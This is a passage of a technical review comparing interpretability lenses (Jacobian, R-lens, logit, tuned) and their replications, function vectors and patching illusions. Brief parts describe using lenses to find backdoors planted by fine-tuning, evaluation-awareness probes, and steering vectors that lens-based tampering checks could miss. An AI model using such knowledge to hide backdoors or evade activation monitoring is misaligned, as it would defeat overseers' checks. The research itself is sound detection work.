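The researchers then repeated the outside swaps while holding the J-space coordinates of the hidden step at their original values. The success rate fell from 28 to 6 percent. The outside part seems to work mainly by causing later layers to write the concept along the lens's directions. Holding about 25 directions fixed could also block other changes that the answer needs, but the result is stronger evidence than the 5 percent in the report experiment. The definition of the lens does not require the model to reach the answer by that route.

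### Early layers and longer names

The readouts are noisy in roughly the first third of the network. Gurnee and colleagues leave open whether these early layers lack concepts that the model could put into words or hold them in a form the average Jacobian can't decode. There is some evidence for the second explanation. Yan and colleagues found that the lens's approximation errors in Qwen3-8B were larger for layers further from the output. *Probing the "Conscious" Mind* (2026) reports on a variant called the R-lens, which replaces ordinary gradients with coefficients from layer-wise relevance propagation, a method for tracing an output back through a network. The R-lens showed fewer irrelevant tokens than the Jacobian lens and revealed some hidden steps earlier. So the Jacobian lens causes at least some of the noise in early layers.

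The Jacobian lens's restriction to single-token names is a harder limit, and the six prompt sets don't test it because every hidden step in them is a single-token word. When Gurnee and colleagues used hidden steps of one to four tokens, the Jacobian lens recovered the longer ones much less often, and its swaps also succeeded much less often. For the hidden step "photosynthesis", its closest result was "phot". The template lens did about equally well at every length.

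In *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs*, Gong, Huang and Wang (2026) use such fragments as clues to whole phrases. For example, to answer "event horizon" when given a description of a boundary around an object that traps light, Llama 3.1 8B should first identify the object as a black hole. The Jacobian lens shows only "black", in eighth place. Their Concept Lens takes high-ranking tokens as possible first words and has the model complete them, given the original prompt. It then makes a vector for each candidate phrase and uses the Jacobian lens to compare the vector's effect with that of the original activation.

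Across 2,400 two-hop prompts and five models, the right phrase reached the top ten for 36.6 percent of prompts when the method started from the Jacobian lens, 54.5 percent when it started from the R-lens, and 21.7 percent with the template lens.

Most failures came from the search for candidates. When the experimenters added the right phrase to the candidate list, it reached the top ten for 80 to 99 percent of prompts. Unlike the Jacobian lens, the search can also produce a candidate from the prompt rather than the activation. Given the prompt and the correct first token, the models completed the phrase correctly in 89.9 percent of cases. Only comparing the candidate with the activation, and swapping along the resulting vectors, can show that the activation represents the phrase.

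## The Jacobian lens retested on open models

Outsiders cannot repeat Anthropic's experiments with the Jacobian lens exactly because they cannot read Claude's activations, but several people soon fitted the lens to open models. One found that it performed worse than the logit lens at every layer, and another found that it performed better on every set of prompts. Much of the difference arises because they measured different things.

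### GPT-2 and the next token

The most negative result comes from GPT-2. The experimenter, a self-described beginner who used AI to write all the code, fitted the lens on 30 sequences of text, where Anthropic had used 1,000. The main test used 60 prompts and measured how highly each lens ranked GPT-2's own top next token. In GPT-2 small, the Jacobian lens's median rank was in the thousands at early layers and between about 5 and 38 in the last two. The logit lens's median rank stayed between 1 and 43 and was better at all 11 layers. In GPT-2 medium, the logit lens did better at 22 of 23 layers and effectively tied at the other.

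The small scale and the inexperience probably don't explain this. The experimenter compared the Jacobian with the effect of perturbing the network, and the two agreed to about one part in a million. Refitting on 150 sequences didn't change the result. Leaving the first 32 positions of each sequence out of the fit mattered more, improving the average rank in early layers from 8,320 to 408. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* notes that the lens's reference code skips the first 16 positions because their activations have atypical statistics. The best version still did far worse than the logit lens.

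The experimenter took the result as evidence against the claim that the Jacobian lens corrects for changing coordinates. But Gurnee and colleagues report the same ranking for Claude on this measure, and a lens that ranks "spiders" first after "the animal that spins webs has" is bound to score lower on it. The logit lens also works unusually well on GPT-2. The experimenter didn't test for hidden steps, so the result doesn't contradict the original findings about them.

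The result of a second test is harder to explain away. The experimenter also scored the five following tokens, reading from layer 9, and the Jacobian lens was worse by 8 to 9 nats at every distance. A gap of 8 nats is a factor of about 3,000 in probability. One might expect the lens to do well here, because it averages effects on later positions as well as the current one. This result is evidence against treating its readout as a forecast of the next few words. It is weaker evidence about whether the readout shows hidden steps, because the next five words of most texts include several like "the" and "of", and a model may never write the hidden step.

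The experimenter also reported that this gap widened in the larger model, but the published figures for GPT-2 medium are smaller, at 5.0 nats for the nearest token and about 7.2 for the last three. Unlike in the smaller model, the gap grew with distance.

Next-token agreement doesn't rank the Jacobian lens and the logit lens consistently across models and layers. *JLence*, a reproduction on Qwen2.5 and Gemma 2 models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters, found that the logit lens matched or beat the Jacobian lens in the middle layers of the smallest model. At layer 19 of the 7-billion-parameter Qwen, however, the Jacobian lens's top token matched the model's in 10.7 percent of cases, compared with 2.7 percent for the logit lens. The Jacobian lens also did better in the middle layers of Gemma-2-9b, but the logit lens did better in the late layers.

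### Winning with filler words

To try to improve the Jacobian lens's poor results on GPT-2, the experimenter set all but the largest 1 percent of the Jacobian's entries to zero. The resulting lens beat the logit lens at 7 of 11 layers. But only nine different tokens ever ranked first across the 60 prompts, and the top five tokens were always filler such as commas and spaces. The remaining entries traced back to two coordinates known to take extreme values in GPT-2. A lens that depends on so few coordinates can produce nearly the same list for every text, much like the constant readout, which ignores its input.

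Such a list scores well on median rank. If a readout always orders the vocabulary from the most common token to the least, its median rank is the number of common tokens needed to cover half of the correct answers, which is tiny compared with the size of GPT-2's vocabulary. The median also doesn't depend on how badly the readout ranks the other half.

Word frequency affected the ordinary lenses too. Both add GPT-2's final bias, which shifts each token's score by a fixed amount, whatever the text. In a sample of 300,000 tokens, these amounts had a correlation of 0.66 with the logarithm of token frequency. When the experimenter subtracted them, the median rank at the first layer worsened from 43 to 910 for the logit lens and from 2,759 to 40,992 for the Jacobian lens. A random ordering would give about 25,000, half the size of the vocabulary.

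Most of the logit lens's apparent success at that layer therefore came from a term that doesn't depend on the prompt. But the logit lens still won at all 11 layers after the subtraction, so frequency inflated the scores but didn't change which lens won. Anyone who reports a rank score could easily detect the false win by counting the distinct top tokens.

### Hidden steps in Qwen 3.6 27B

*A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper* includes a replication closer to the original experiments. Neel Nanda, Camila Blank and Agam Bhatia fitted the lens to Qwen 3.6 27B using 25 passages of 128 tokens. They had to write new prompts that this weaker model could answer. For comparison, they also read or swapped the answer and the Chinese word for the hidden step, and they read the hidden step with the logit lens.

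| Experiment | Result on Qwen 3.6 27B |
|---|---|
| Multilingual prompts | Held, for both reading and swapping |
| Typos | Held |
| Associations | Low scores, but the researchers count it as a success |
| Two-hop facts | Swapping the hidden step had a weak effect; swapping the answer worked better |
| Poetry | Failed |
| Arithmetic | Failed |
| Reporting a chosen item | Swaps had a weak positive effect |
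| Concentrating on a topic | Moderate success |

Nanda says the two failures could come from mistakes in the replication or from the model's weaker abilities. The test for associations accepted only one word per passage, and the researchers judged it a success after inspecting examples and finding that related words ranked much higher than others. That makes the readouts plausible, but it is weaker evidence than a score fixed in advance.

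Their reading score, the harmonic mean of the hidden step's ranks, also gives heavy weight to occasional successes. Ranks of 1, 1,000 and 1,000 have a harmonic mean of about 3, the same as if every rank were 3.

The two-hop result is the most instructive, because without the answer swap it would have looked like a weak success. Swapping the coordinates c₁ and c₂ along two directions v₁ and v₂ changes the activation by

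(c₁ − c₂)(v₂ − v₁)

Now suppose that the direction for Paris is the sum of a "French" part and a "capital" part, and that the direction for France is the sum of the same "French" part and a "country" part. If Tokyo and Japan have the same structure, then

Japan − France = Japanese − French = Tokyo − Paris

The two swaps move the activation along the same line and can differ only in how far they move it. Swapping France for Japan could therefore change Paris to Tokyo even if the model never computes the country.

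Comparing swaps of the hidden step with swaps of the answer helps to separate the possibilities. Gurnee and colleagues found that swaps of the hidden step took effect at earlier layers, which should not happen if both edits act along the same direction. In Qwen, swapping the answer worked better than swapping the hidden step. Nanda suspects that the questions were too easy and included too many pairs like France and Paris.

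This means the successful swaps are no longer evidence that Qwen takes the hidden step. It doesn't show that Qwen skips the step, since an edit to the answer acts directly on the word that the test scores. Pairs such as "spider" and "8" would make a better test, because there is less reason to expect a number to share a direction with an animal.

The replication also found an unplanned pattern in Qwen, whose vocabulary contains whole Chinese phrases as single tokens, including several that mean "what does this mean". The phrases with that meaning appeared in the readout more often on crossword clues, puns and unexpected line breaks than on Wikipedia text. Qwen recognized the pun in "A boiled egg every morning is hard to beat", but after the researchers subtracted the phrases' directions from its activations, it praised the egg's nutritional value.

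They call the finding preliminary. They had picked prompts on which the phrases were prominent, and ablating the directions had little effect, unlike pushing against them. Still, they could not have found this with a test that scores only hidden steps chosen in advance.

### Swaps that change too much

*JLence* shows why a swap needs other kinds of controls. In Gemma-2-9b, exchanging France for China changed the model's answers about France's capital, language, continent and currency to the Chinese ones. But the same edit also changed the answer to a question about Germany from Berlin (probability 0.58) to Beijing (probability 0.72). The direction for France apparently stands for something closer to "European country". The Germany control held in the 7-billion-parameter Qwen but failed in both the 1.5-billion-parameter version and the larger Gemma, so results on this control do not improve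 steadily with size.

The selectivity that Anthropic reported also did not reproduce. In these smaller models, swapping Spanish for French changed both the model's answers about the language of a passage and the language in which it continued the passage, whereas Claude kept writing in Spanish. Removing 40 of the lens's main directions from Gemma reduced performance on multi-step reasoning by 35.6 percent, compared with 31.8 percent for removing a random subspace of the same size. The drop therefore doesn't show that reasoning depends especially on the lens's directions.

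*JLence* attributes the difference to the size of the models. The difference may also come from the method, because the Gemma test removed the same directions for every text, while Anthropic's test removed the directions most active at each position. A version of the test that chose directions for each input gave no clearer result on the two Qwen models.

On a prompt asking for the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands, the Jacobian lens ranked "Paris" first at layer 25 of Gemma's 42, six layers before the logit lens did, with "France" close behind. This is good evidence that the Jacobian lens can read earlier layers than the logit lens can. However, the result is only weak evidence that the model used France as an intermediate step, because the Eiffel Tower is in Paris and the model could have linked the two directly.

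### The R-lens and the early layers

Software computes a Jacobian by multiplying derivatives backwards from the final layer, so errors can accumulate on the way to the early layers. The R-lens, released in August 2026, replaces the derivatives in three places and leaves the model's forward computation and the rest of the Jacobian lens unchanged.

Normalization divides a vector by a measure of its size. Making the vector 1 percent longer leaves the result unchanged, so the ordinary derivative in that direction is zero. The R-lens treats the divisor as a constant, so the same change makes the result 1 percent longer.

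The second change concerns a function that many MLPs apply to each number, SiLU(z) = z σ(z), where σ rises smoothly from 0 to 1. Its derivative is

σ(z) + z σ(z)(1 − σ(z))

and the R-lens keeps only the first term. At z = −1.28, the ordinary derivative is almost exactly zero even though the function's value is −0.28. The R-lens uses 0.22 instead.

These MLPs also multiply two branches together. If both branches grow by 1 percent, the product grows by about 2 percent. Ordinary derivatives include both contributions in full, but the R-lens halves each one.

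After these changes, the matrix is closer to a measure of how much each part of the activation contributes to the result, and it no longer gives the true effect of a small change to the activation. The R-lens therefore only partly keeps the causal definition that distinguished the Jacobian lens, and the argument for using it depends on how well it performs.

The R-lens's developers tested it on two-hop facts, multilingual prompts, associations, typos and poetry. They measured pass@10, the share of prompts on which the hidden step was among the lens's top ten tokens, and averaged it over layers instead of taking the best layer. The R-lens had no advantage on the smallest ordinary model or the smallest mixture-of-experts model, a type that uses only some of its components for each token. It did better on all the others. Its lead grew with model size and was largest on DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which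 has 284 billion parameters.

For DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the developers tried several versions of the R-lens and kept the one with the best readouts, but they used the standard recipe for the Jacobian lens, according to their download page for the lenses, *J-lens / R-lens / Template-lens artifacts*. This may have inflated the largest result in the trend. It can't account for the gains on the 27-billion-parameter ordinary models, where the R-lens used only the three changes above.

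The developers also tested the lenses on 30 two-hop questions. They ablated each lens's direction for the hidden step at the second-to-last token and sampled eight answers before and after. On nearly every model, ablating the R-lens direction reduced accuracy much more than ablating the Jacobian or logit lens direction. The exceptions were the two smaller mixture-of-experts models when the edit covered only the first half of the layers. The developers did not report a control with random directions, so some of the difference could reflect how much of the activation each edit removed.

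The R-lens's readouts are also evidence that early layers hold words that the Jacobian lens fails to decode. In a question about the capital of the country where sushi originated, the R-lens showed "Japan" on the word "sushi" at layer 2, while the Jacobian lens didn't show it until layer 14. On "Verona", the R-lens ranked "Italy" first around layer 5, where the Jacobian lens ranked it below 1,000th.

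These examples don't show that the model has begun to answer the question, since the word "sushi" may bring up "Japan" whatever the question is. The ablations in the first half of the layers are better evidence, because they edited a later token and still reduced accuracy on most models.

Most of the concepts reappear in later layers, where the Jacobian lens finds them. The developers therefore recommend the R-lens mainly for tracking when a concept appears, and less for checking whether it is present. The averaged pass@10 score can rise when a lens shows the same concept in more layers.

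### Later comparisons

Retests by others mostly reproduce the original ranking when they use the original criterion. *The Jacobian lens* reran Anthropic's six sets of prompts on an open model, scoring each lens by its best rank over 23 layers. The Jacobian lens beat the logit lens on all six sets. On typos, the Jacobian lens scored 0.781 and the logit lens scored 0.432.

The evidence from Minerva-7B is weaker. *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* counted the prompts on which only one of the two lenses detected information that the model was suppressing. In early layers, the Jacobian lens alone succeeded on six prompts and the logit lens alone on four, a difference the paper attributes to noise. In later middle layers, the count was four to zero in favour of the Jacobian lens, which the paper calls "absolute dominance". If either lens were equally likely to be the one that succeeded on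 each prompt, a four-to-zero split in one direction or the other would still occur about one time in eight.

*Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* compares how well the lenses find backdoors, hidden behaviours that a secret trigger switches on. The researchers subtracted the weights of Qwen3.5-4B from those of a version with a backdoor, extracted the directions that had changed most, and decoded them with the lenses. If the backdoor made the model talk about whales, a good lens would rank "whale" near the top of its decoded words.

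The Jacobian lens improved the target word's median rank across layers in 10 of 12 settings. It rarely improved the ranking that combined all layers, because it also raised the same unrelated words in many layers. A refinement, the J++-lens, did better than the logit lens in all 12 settings. It uses derivatives like the R-lens's, averages them separately over eight groups of similar activations, and combines the groups using weights fitted on questions with known hidden steps. A good score on similar questions would therefore not be independent evidence for the J++-lens, but the backdoor test is, because the fitting did not involve backdoors. When the researchers decoded differences between activations instead of model weights, both lenses gave mixed results.

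The result can also depend on how the readout is scored, so a weak result doesn't necessarily mean the lens failed. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) tested whether the lens's readout just before a reply could predict a marker of the model's awareness of being tested. With Anthropic's word list, the median AUROC over four sets of prompts was 0.531, barely above chance. It rose to 0.717 with an extended list and a score based on differences.

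Dimofte, Bau and colleagues (2026), in *Model Internals Speak Volumes*, obtained both a good score and a bad score from the same lens on the same activations. They studied two open models that reason in text while moving through small mazes. They interrupted a model's reasoning at each position and made it answer, to find out which move it favoured at that point. They then measured how much probability the lens assigned to words about direction, and used this to choose positions for a linear probe.

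In GPT-OSS-20B, the Jacobian lens helped find the positions where the model held information about its next move, but it was barely better than chance at identifying the move. A probe trained on random positions predicted the favoured move with 75.1 percent accuracy at positions chosen with the Jacobian lens, compared with 69.8 percent at positions chosen with the logit lens and 65.5 percent at random positions. When Dimofte and colleagues instead took the Jacobian lens's highest-ranked move as the prediction, it was right 26.6 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent by chance.

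## Function vectors: directions that steer the model but cannot be read

A function vector is a direction that makes a model perform a task, such as giving a word's opposite, when an experimenter adds it to an activation. It can reliably change the output even when a lens decodes it as gibberish. This gap between what affects a model and what a lens can decode is wider than in the maze experiments.

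### Extracting and injecting a task

Language models can pick up a task from examples. After "hot: cold, big: small, fast:", a model will usually write "slow", although the prompt never mentions opposites. In *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, Todd, Li and colleagues (2023) looked for the part of the model that represents the task. They searched among the attention heads, which move information between tokens. GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, has 16 heads in each of its 28 layers.

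For each task, they recorded every head's average output at the last token of prompts with correct examples. They then shuffled the answers in the examples, so that the prompt no longer demonstrated the task, and replaced one head's output with its recorded average. The head's score is the resulting gain:

effect = P(correct answer | shuffled prompt, head replaced) − P(correct answer | shuffled prompt)

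They kept the 10 heads with the highest average effect across all tasks. The function vector for a task t is the sum of those heads' average outputs:

v(t) = Σ ā(t, head)

*Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025) uses the same procedure to score heads on 37 tasks.

The experimenter injects the vector by adding it to the residual stream at the last token of a prompt without examples, about a third of the way through the model. Across six tasks, this raised GPT-J's accuracy from 5.5 to 57.5 percent and Llama 2 70B's from 8.2 to 83.8 percent. Todd and colleagues tested only questions that the model could answer when given ten examples. Adding the average activation of a whole layer raised GPT-J's accuracy to only 9.5 percent, so the choice of heads to sum matters. The vector for opposites also worked in ordinary sentences that looked nothing like the original prompts.

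The same vector has to produce "slow" after "fast" and "cold" after "hot", so it can't contain the answer. Later layers must combine it with the input word. Consistent with this, the vectors lost most of their effect when Todd and colleagues added them in late layers, where little computation remains.

A lens still sometimes showed what kind of answer the task needed. When Todd and colleagues applied the unembedding to the vector for capital cities, the top tokens were "Moscow", "Bangkok" and "Paris". The vector for opposites gave words such as "lesser" and "negate", but the one for translation into French gave nonsense.

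They then tested whether these words captured what made the vectors work. For each task, they constructed a new vector whose readout matched the original's top 100 tokens almost exactly. Accuracy fell from 48.2 percent with the original vector to 4.8 percent with the new one on opposites, and from 83.2 to 58.1 percent on capitals. Someone who read only the top tokens could not tell that the original vector worked much better.

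### Steering where the lens shows no answer

In *Steerable but Not Decodable*, Nadaf (2026) compared the results of steering and the logit lens on 12 tasks in six models: the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B. Nadaf computed the vectors by a simpler method, subtracting the average activation on prompts without examples from the average on prompts with five. Nadaf then added each vector at a range of layers and strengths, using eight phrasings of each task, and kept the best result.

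Nadaf expected to find tasks where the lens showed the answer but steering failed. Steering counted as successful if its accuracy exceeded 10 percent, and the lens if the answer was among its top ten tokens for more than 10 percent of prompts at some layer. Both succeeded in 58 of the 72 combinations of task and model, and neither did in one. Steering alone succeeded in ten, and the lens alone in only three.

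The table shows those ten, with steering figures for the best phrasing. The last column gives the top-ten accuracy of a small neural network that Nadaf trained to read the answer from activations, followed by the accuracy of an identical network trained on shuffled answers.

| Model and task | Accuracy without steering | Steered accuracy | Logit lens, top ten | Trained network / control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
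| Llama base, capitals | 8% | 88% | 5.6% | 39.6% / 12.5% |
| Llama base, categories | 4% | 40% | 2.3% | 44.1% / 18.4% |
| Llama base, first letters | 17% | 46% | 0.0% | 33.1% / 30.9% |
| Llama base, colours | 3% | 48% | 2.4% | 82.4% / 88.2% |
| Llama instruct, first letters | 27% | 96% | 4.7% | 49.3% / 30.9% |
| Gemma instruct, first letters | 41% | 100% | 8.1% | 91.2% / 34.6% |
| Gemma instruct, colours | 6% | 90% | 5.9% | 88.2% / 93.4% |
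| Mistral instruct, capitals | 2% | 54% | 5.6% | 11.8% / 0.7% |
| Mistral instruct, colours | 2% | 88% | 7.1% | 88.2% / 98.5% |
| Mistral instruct, synonyms | 9% | 44% | 9.1% | 4.9% / 4.2% |

The count depends partly on using the best phrasing. Steering on Llama's category task averaged only 8.5 percent across all eight phrasings, which is below Nadaf's own threshold.

A larger problem is that the lens readings came from the models before steering. In seven of the ten cases, the unsteered model answered fewer than 10 percent of the questions correctly. If a model isn't going to output "Paris", a lens that doesn't show "Paris" hasn't necessarily missed anything. These results show that a model can have an ability it isn't using, and that a readout of its current activations may not reveal it.

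Nadaf also applied the logit lens after steering, which is a fairer comparison. For capitals on the Llama base model, the expected token was in the lens's top ten for at most 7.8 percent of prompts at any later layer, even though steering accuracy reached 88 percent. But at the last layer, the logit lens is the model's own next-token calculation. If the readings include that layer, as the unsteered ones do, the steered model rarely ranked the expected token among its ten most likely next tokens. This could be due to a difference in scoring, because steering succeeded if the answer appeared anywhere in the next five tokens, whereas the lens was checked only for the answer's first token in the next position. The low figure is therefore weak evidence that the model computed the answer in a form the lens couldn't read.

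On the instruction-tuned Mistral, by contrast, steering raised the lens's score for colours from 1.2 to 91.8 percent. Nadaf suggests that function vectors write readable answers in Mistral but redirect the computation less visibly in Llama and Gemma. This difference doesn't hold for every task, since steering barely changed the lens's score for capitals on the same Mistral model.

Decoding the vectors themselves gives firmer evidence because it doesn't depend on when the answer appears. Vectors that steered with over 90 percent accuracy decoded to fragments such as "deo" and "aber". On average, at most 3.5 percent of a vector's top 50 tokens were correct answers to any question in the task. Someone using the logit lens to check an activation for tampering could easily miss such a vector.

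### Why better decoders didn't settle it

The logit lens might have failed because the middle layers use different coordinates from the output. Nadaf tested this with a restricted tuned lens:

T(h) = (1 + δ) ⊙ h + b

Here ⊙ multiplies each number in the activation by its own factor. This check covered 14 cases where steering had worked and the logit lens had failed, a slightly different count from the main comparison. The lens now succeeded in one of them. For first letters on the instruction-tuned Llama, the top-ten score rose from 4.7 to 12.8 percent.

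The restriction makes this a weak test. Suppose a middle layer stores "France" in the fifth number of the activation, while the unembedding reads it from the ninth. The full tuned lens can move the information because its matrix mixes the numbers, but Nadaf's version can only multiply each number by a constant and add another. We learn less about what the activation holds when this less capable decoder fails, although Nadaf calls the restriction conservative and says it makes a failure more informative.

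The two lenses also had different training targets. Belrose and colleagues trained theirs to match the model's output probabilities, while Nadaf minimized the squared distance to the final activation. That distance depends mostly on whatever varies most in the final activation, which need not include the answer. Layers that needed larger corrections tended to become less readable after correction (a correlation of −0.478).

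The small neural network was a stronger decoder, and it closed five of the ten gaps. Its clearest success was on first letters in the instruction-tuned Gemma, where it scored 91.2 percent and a control trained on shuffled answers scored 34.6 percent. On colours, the network scored over 80 percent on all six models, but this is not evidence of successful decoding, because the control scored even higher. There are so few common colours that ten guesses usually include the right one.

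Nadaf calls the remaining five cases "invisible to every decoder we tried", but the network's failures are weak evidence about whether an activation contains the answer. On capitals in the Gemma base model, the network found none of the answers, while the logit lens, a simpler decoder, found 93 percent. Nadaf trained the network on about four fifths of the 90 countries and tested it on the rest, so few of the capitals it had to name were in its training data.

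Nadaf acknowledges that a larger decoder, a decoder with attention, or longer training might recover more. If such a decoder found answers in the early layers where the vectors work best, Nadaf would narrow the conclusion from a "computational instruction" to a "nonlinearly encoded instruction". Even then, the decoder would have found the answer in the activation rather than in the function vector, which is the same for every question.

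### Intervention as a common yardstick

If lenses and other methods give different readings of an activation, one option is to compare how well each method can be used to control the model. *Towards Unifying Interpretability and Control* (Bhalla, Srinivas and colleagues, 2024) was an early attempt at this, comparing the logit lens, the tuned lens, probes and sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a network that rebuilds each activation from a few directions in a large learned dictionary. People or language models then label the directions.

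Every method except probing turns an activation into a list of feature scores. For a lens, the features are tokens. The experimenter raises the score for one feature, such as "yoga", above all the others, then converts the list back into an activation. Sparse autoencoders already include this reverse step. For the lenses, Bhalla and colleagues used a pseudoinverse, which approximately undoes multiplication by the unembedding. For probes, they added the probe's direction to the activation.

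They used ten simple topics, including coffee, snow and San Francisco, and 210 open-ended prompts, such as "In ten years, I hope to have accomplished". The intervention success rate is the share of outputs that mention the topic. To compare methods fairly, they plotted it against the size of the edit relative to the original activation:

edit size = ‖h′ − h‖ / ‖h‖

Damaging the model is an easy way to get a high success rate. At the strongest setting, the logit lens made Gemma 2 2B output "Yoga, Yoga, Yoga" as its favourite song and then keep repeating the word. A second metric therefore measured coherence, using Llama 3.1 8B to rate each output for grammar, consistency and relevance to the prompt.

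The two lenses generally did best across four models. With their edits, the models mentioned the topic in about 50 to 60 percent of outputs, and coherence stayed within one point of the unedited model's average. Sparse autoencoders needed much larger edits, partly because their labels were unreliable. For example, one feature labelled as references to coffee sometimes stood for beans. The probes classified their training and test sentences perfectly but were also poor at steering, so a probe that detects a topic well may not be able to make the model write about it. Asking the model to talk about the topic gave a better combination of success and coherence than any of the editing methods.

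This measure favours lenses because success means that a particular word appears, and a lens direction is built around that word's score. Writing "yoga" into an activation also doesn't test whether the lens would be right to report "yoga" in an unedited one. The results show that lens directions are good for producing words, which is only part of what a faithful readout needs. The ranking was less stable on more complex features. One of these was making the model write in French, and the logit lens couldn't be used for it because no small set of tokens represents the language.

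Later work also found a gap between detecting and steering. Bhalla and colleagues note similar conclusions from AxBench, a 2025 benchmark. AxBench also supplied a dictionary trained on labelled examples, the only method to rival the lenses on Gemma. Nadaf cites a 2025 study by Arad and colleagues, who found that the sparse autoencoder features that best detect a concept are rarely the ones that best produce it. Nadaf also cites an experiment that found more than 800 nearly perpendicular vectors that each made a model write code. If so many unrelated directions have the same effect, the effect alone can't identify the one the model normally uses. The Jacobian lens's swaps are a stricter test because they require a particular new answer.

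### A patch through a dormant pathway

Even a swap that produces exactly the expected answer can mislead. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, show how with a network small enough to work through by hand. It takes a number x, computes three hidden values and returns x:

h = (x, 0, x)

y = 0 × h₁ + 2 × h₂ + 1 × h₃

The output ignores h₁. It would respond to h₂, but h₂ is always zero, so the answer travels through h₃.

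On input 1, the network has h = (1, 0, 1). Suppose we patch in the value from a run on 5 along the direction (1, 1, 0)/√2. The two runs differ along this direction only because h₁ differs, but the patch changes h₁ and h₂ equally, which gives (3, 2, 1). The output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, the same as on input 5. An experimenter could conclude that the network carries x along this direction, although the patch did not change h₃.

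Makelov and colleagues found the same effect in GPT-2 small, using sentences that mention two people, such as Mary and John, and stop just before naming the person John gives something to. The model should predict "Mary", and earlier work had traced how it uses the order of the names to do this. They used an optimizer to find a direction that shifted the model's prediction towards "John" when patched from a sentence with the names in the other order. They did this separately in the residual stream and in an MLP that earlier work had found to contribute little. The table shows how much of the model's preference for the correct name each patch removed. A value above 100 percent means that the model prefers the wrong name on average.

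| Patch | MLP | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| Direction found by the optimizer | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| Same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| Whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |

The disconnected part of the MLP direction is the part that the MLP's output matrix maps to zero, like h₁. For the residual stream, Makelov and colleagues removed the part that three important attention heads don't use. If a direction carries the information, removing its disconnected part should make little difference, and patching the whole activation should work too. The residual-stream direction passed both checks, and the MLP direction failed both. Makelov and colleagues consider the residual stream, which is where lenses are applied, safer in general because everything that earlier layers contribute at a position passes through it.

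In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject the word "illusion". They argue that information can be spread over many directions, including ones that later components ignore, and that the patches reveal facts about this geometry. They also applied the first check to h₃, the direction that the small network uses. Without its disconnected part, the patch gave 1.8 instead of 5, so the check would wrongly reject h₃.

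That figure depends on the shortened direction keeping its reduced length. The direction gives the full 5 when it is rescaled to length 1, as in the original experiments. But the misleading direction does too, because the network has a single output and only one direction remains once the disconnected part is removed. So the check doesn't distinguish the two directions in this network, with or without rescaling. It is more informative in GPT-2, where the MLP feeds into 768 output dimensions, and patching the whole activation provides separate evidence.

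Wu and colleagues also note that the MLP patch changed the model's answer in only 4.2 percent of cases, and they take this as a failure to find anything. Makelov and colleagues reply that several components usually contribute to the same task, so moving the preference almost halfway is a large effect for one component. For a readout, what the phenomenon is called matters less than whether the model normally uses the direction, which can't be determined from the size of the effect.

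### Backups and abnormal values

Later layers can also hide an effect. Suppose one attention head adds 4 points to the score for "Paris", and a backup head adds 3 points only when the first head's contribution is missing. Ablating the first head lowers the score by just 1 point, so the head looks unimportant. McGrath and colleagues found this kind of compensation in the 7-billion-parameter model they tested, and Makelov and colleagues describe it as a source of false negatives.

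One control is to hold the backup head at its value from the unedited run, which reveals the full 4-point effect. That figure is the relevant one for explaining how the model normally reaches "Paris", but someone who wants to stop the model from saying "Paris" needs to know that ablating the first head will barely help.

An edit can also create an effect by pushing activations outside their normal range. For example, a concept's value might lie between 0 and 6 on ordinary text, while a later neuron responds only to values above 10. If an experimenter adds 8 to a value of 5, the neuron switches on and may change the answer, even though it plays no part in the model's computation on ordinary text.

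It helps to keep edits small and compare them with random edits of the same size. It also helps to replace a value with one from another text, as Belrose and colleagues did when they tested the tuned lens. But natural values can still form an unnatural combination. In the small network, the patch copied a value that occurs on a real input, yet no input produces (3, 2, 1), because h₂ is always zero. In GPT-2, Makelov and colleagues plotted the MLP's output before and after the patch and found that the patch had moved the output outside its usual distribution. Plots like this are a more direct check than limiting the size of the edit.

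### Maps that can fit any algorithm

Some researchers propose a whole algorithm for a task and then search for a map between its variables and the model's activations. They use the map to change a variable's value in the activations and check whether the model gives the answer that the algorithm predicts. This test becomes too easy to pass if the map is flexible enough. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter et al., 2025) argues that with no limit on the map's complexity, any network can be made to fit any algorithm.

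Suppose a model has memorized the answers to two questions. Asking for the capital of the country that makes champagne sets its activation to 1, and it outputs "Paris". Asking the same question about sushi sets the activation to 2, and it outputs "Tokyo". A researcher's map translates 1 as "France" and 2 as "Japan". To test the map, the researcher changes "France" to "Japan", which changes the activation from 1 to 2, and the model outputs "Tokyo". The test succeeds even though the model never works out a country. A map that translated the numbers as "wine" and "fish" would pass the same test. With more questions, an unrestricted map could identify each question from its activation and look up whatever label the researcher's algorithm needs.

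Wu and colleagues describe a simpler version of the problem in a factual recall experiment by Makelov and colleagues, who fitted each direction to a single pair of facts so that patching would, for example, change "Paris" to "Rome". Such a direction fits a dummy algorithm that returns the other prompt's answer, which doesn't explain how the model recalls facts. Wu and colleagues recommend fitting on many examples and testing on unseen ones.

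That rules out memorization but not dormant pathways. In the experiment with names, Makelov and colleagues tested on unseen names, objects and sentence patterns, and the misleading direction still worked. They also replaced the MLP's weights with random numbers and found a direction with an even stronger effect. Running the same search on a randomized network is therefore a useful control, because any success there must come from the search or the rest of the model. A swap along logit-lens directions needs no search, since those directions come from the unembedding and are not fitted to the test. However, an oversized edit can still mislead.

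## Activation oracles, judged by answers to questions

Researchers can give an activation to a second language model and ask it a question in English, such as "Which country is this about?", whereas a lens ranks single tokens. A model that writes text about another model's activations is called a verbalizer, and a verbalizer that takes arbitrary questions is called an activation oracle. Researchers usually score an oracle by how often it correctly answers questions whose answers they already know. But an oracle can also draw on facts it learned in its own training, so a correct answer may depend little on the activation.

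### Training a model to read activations

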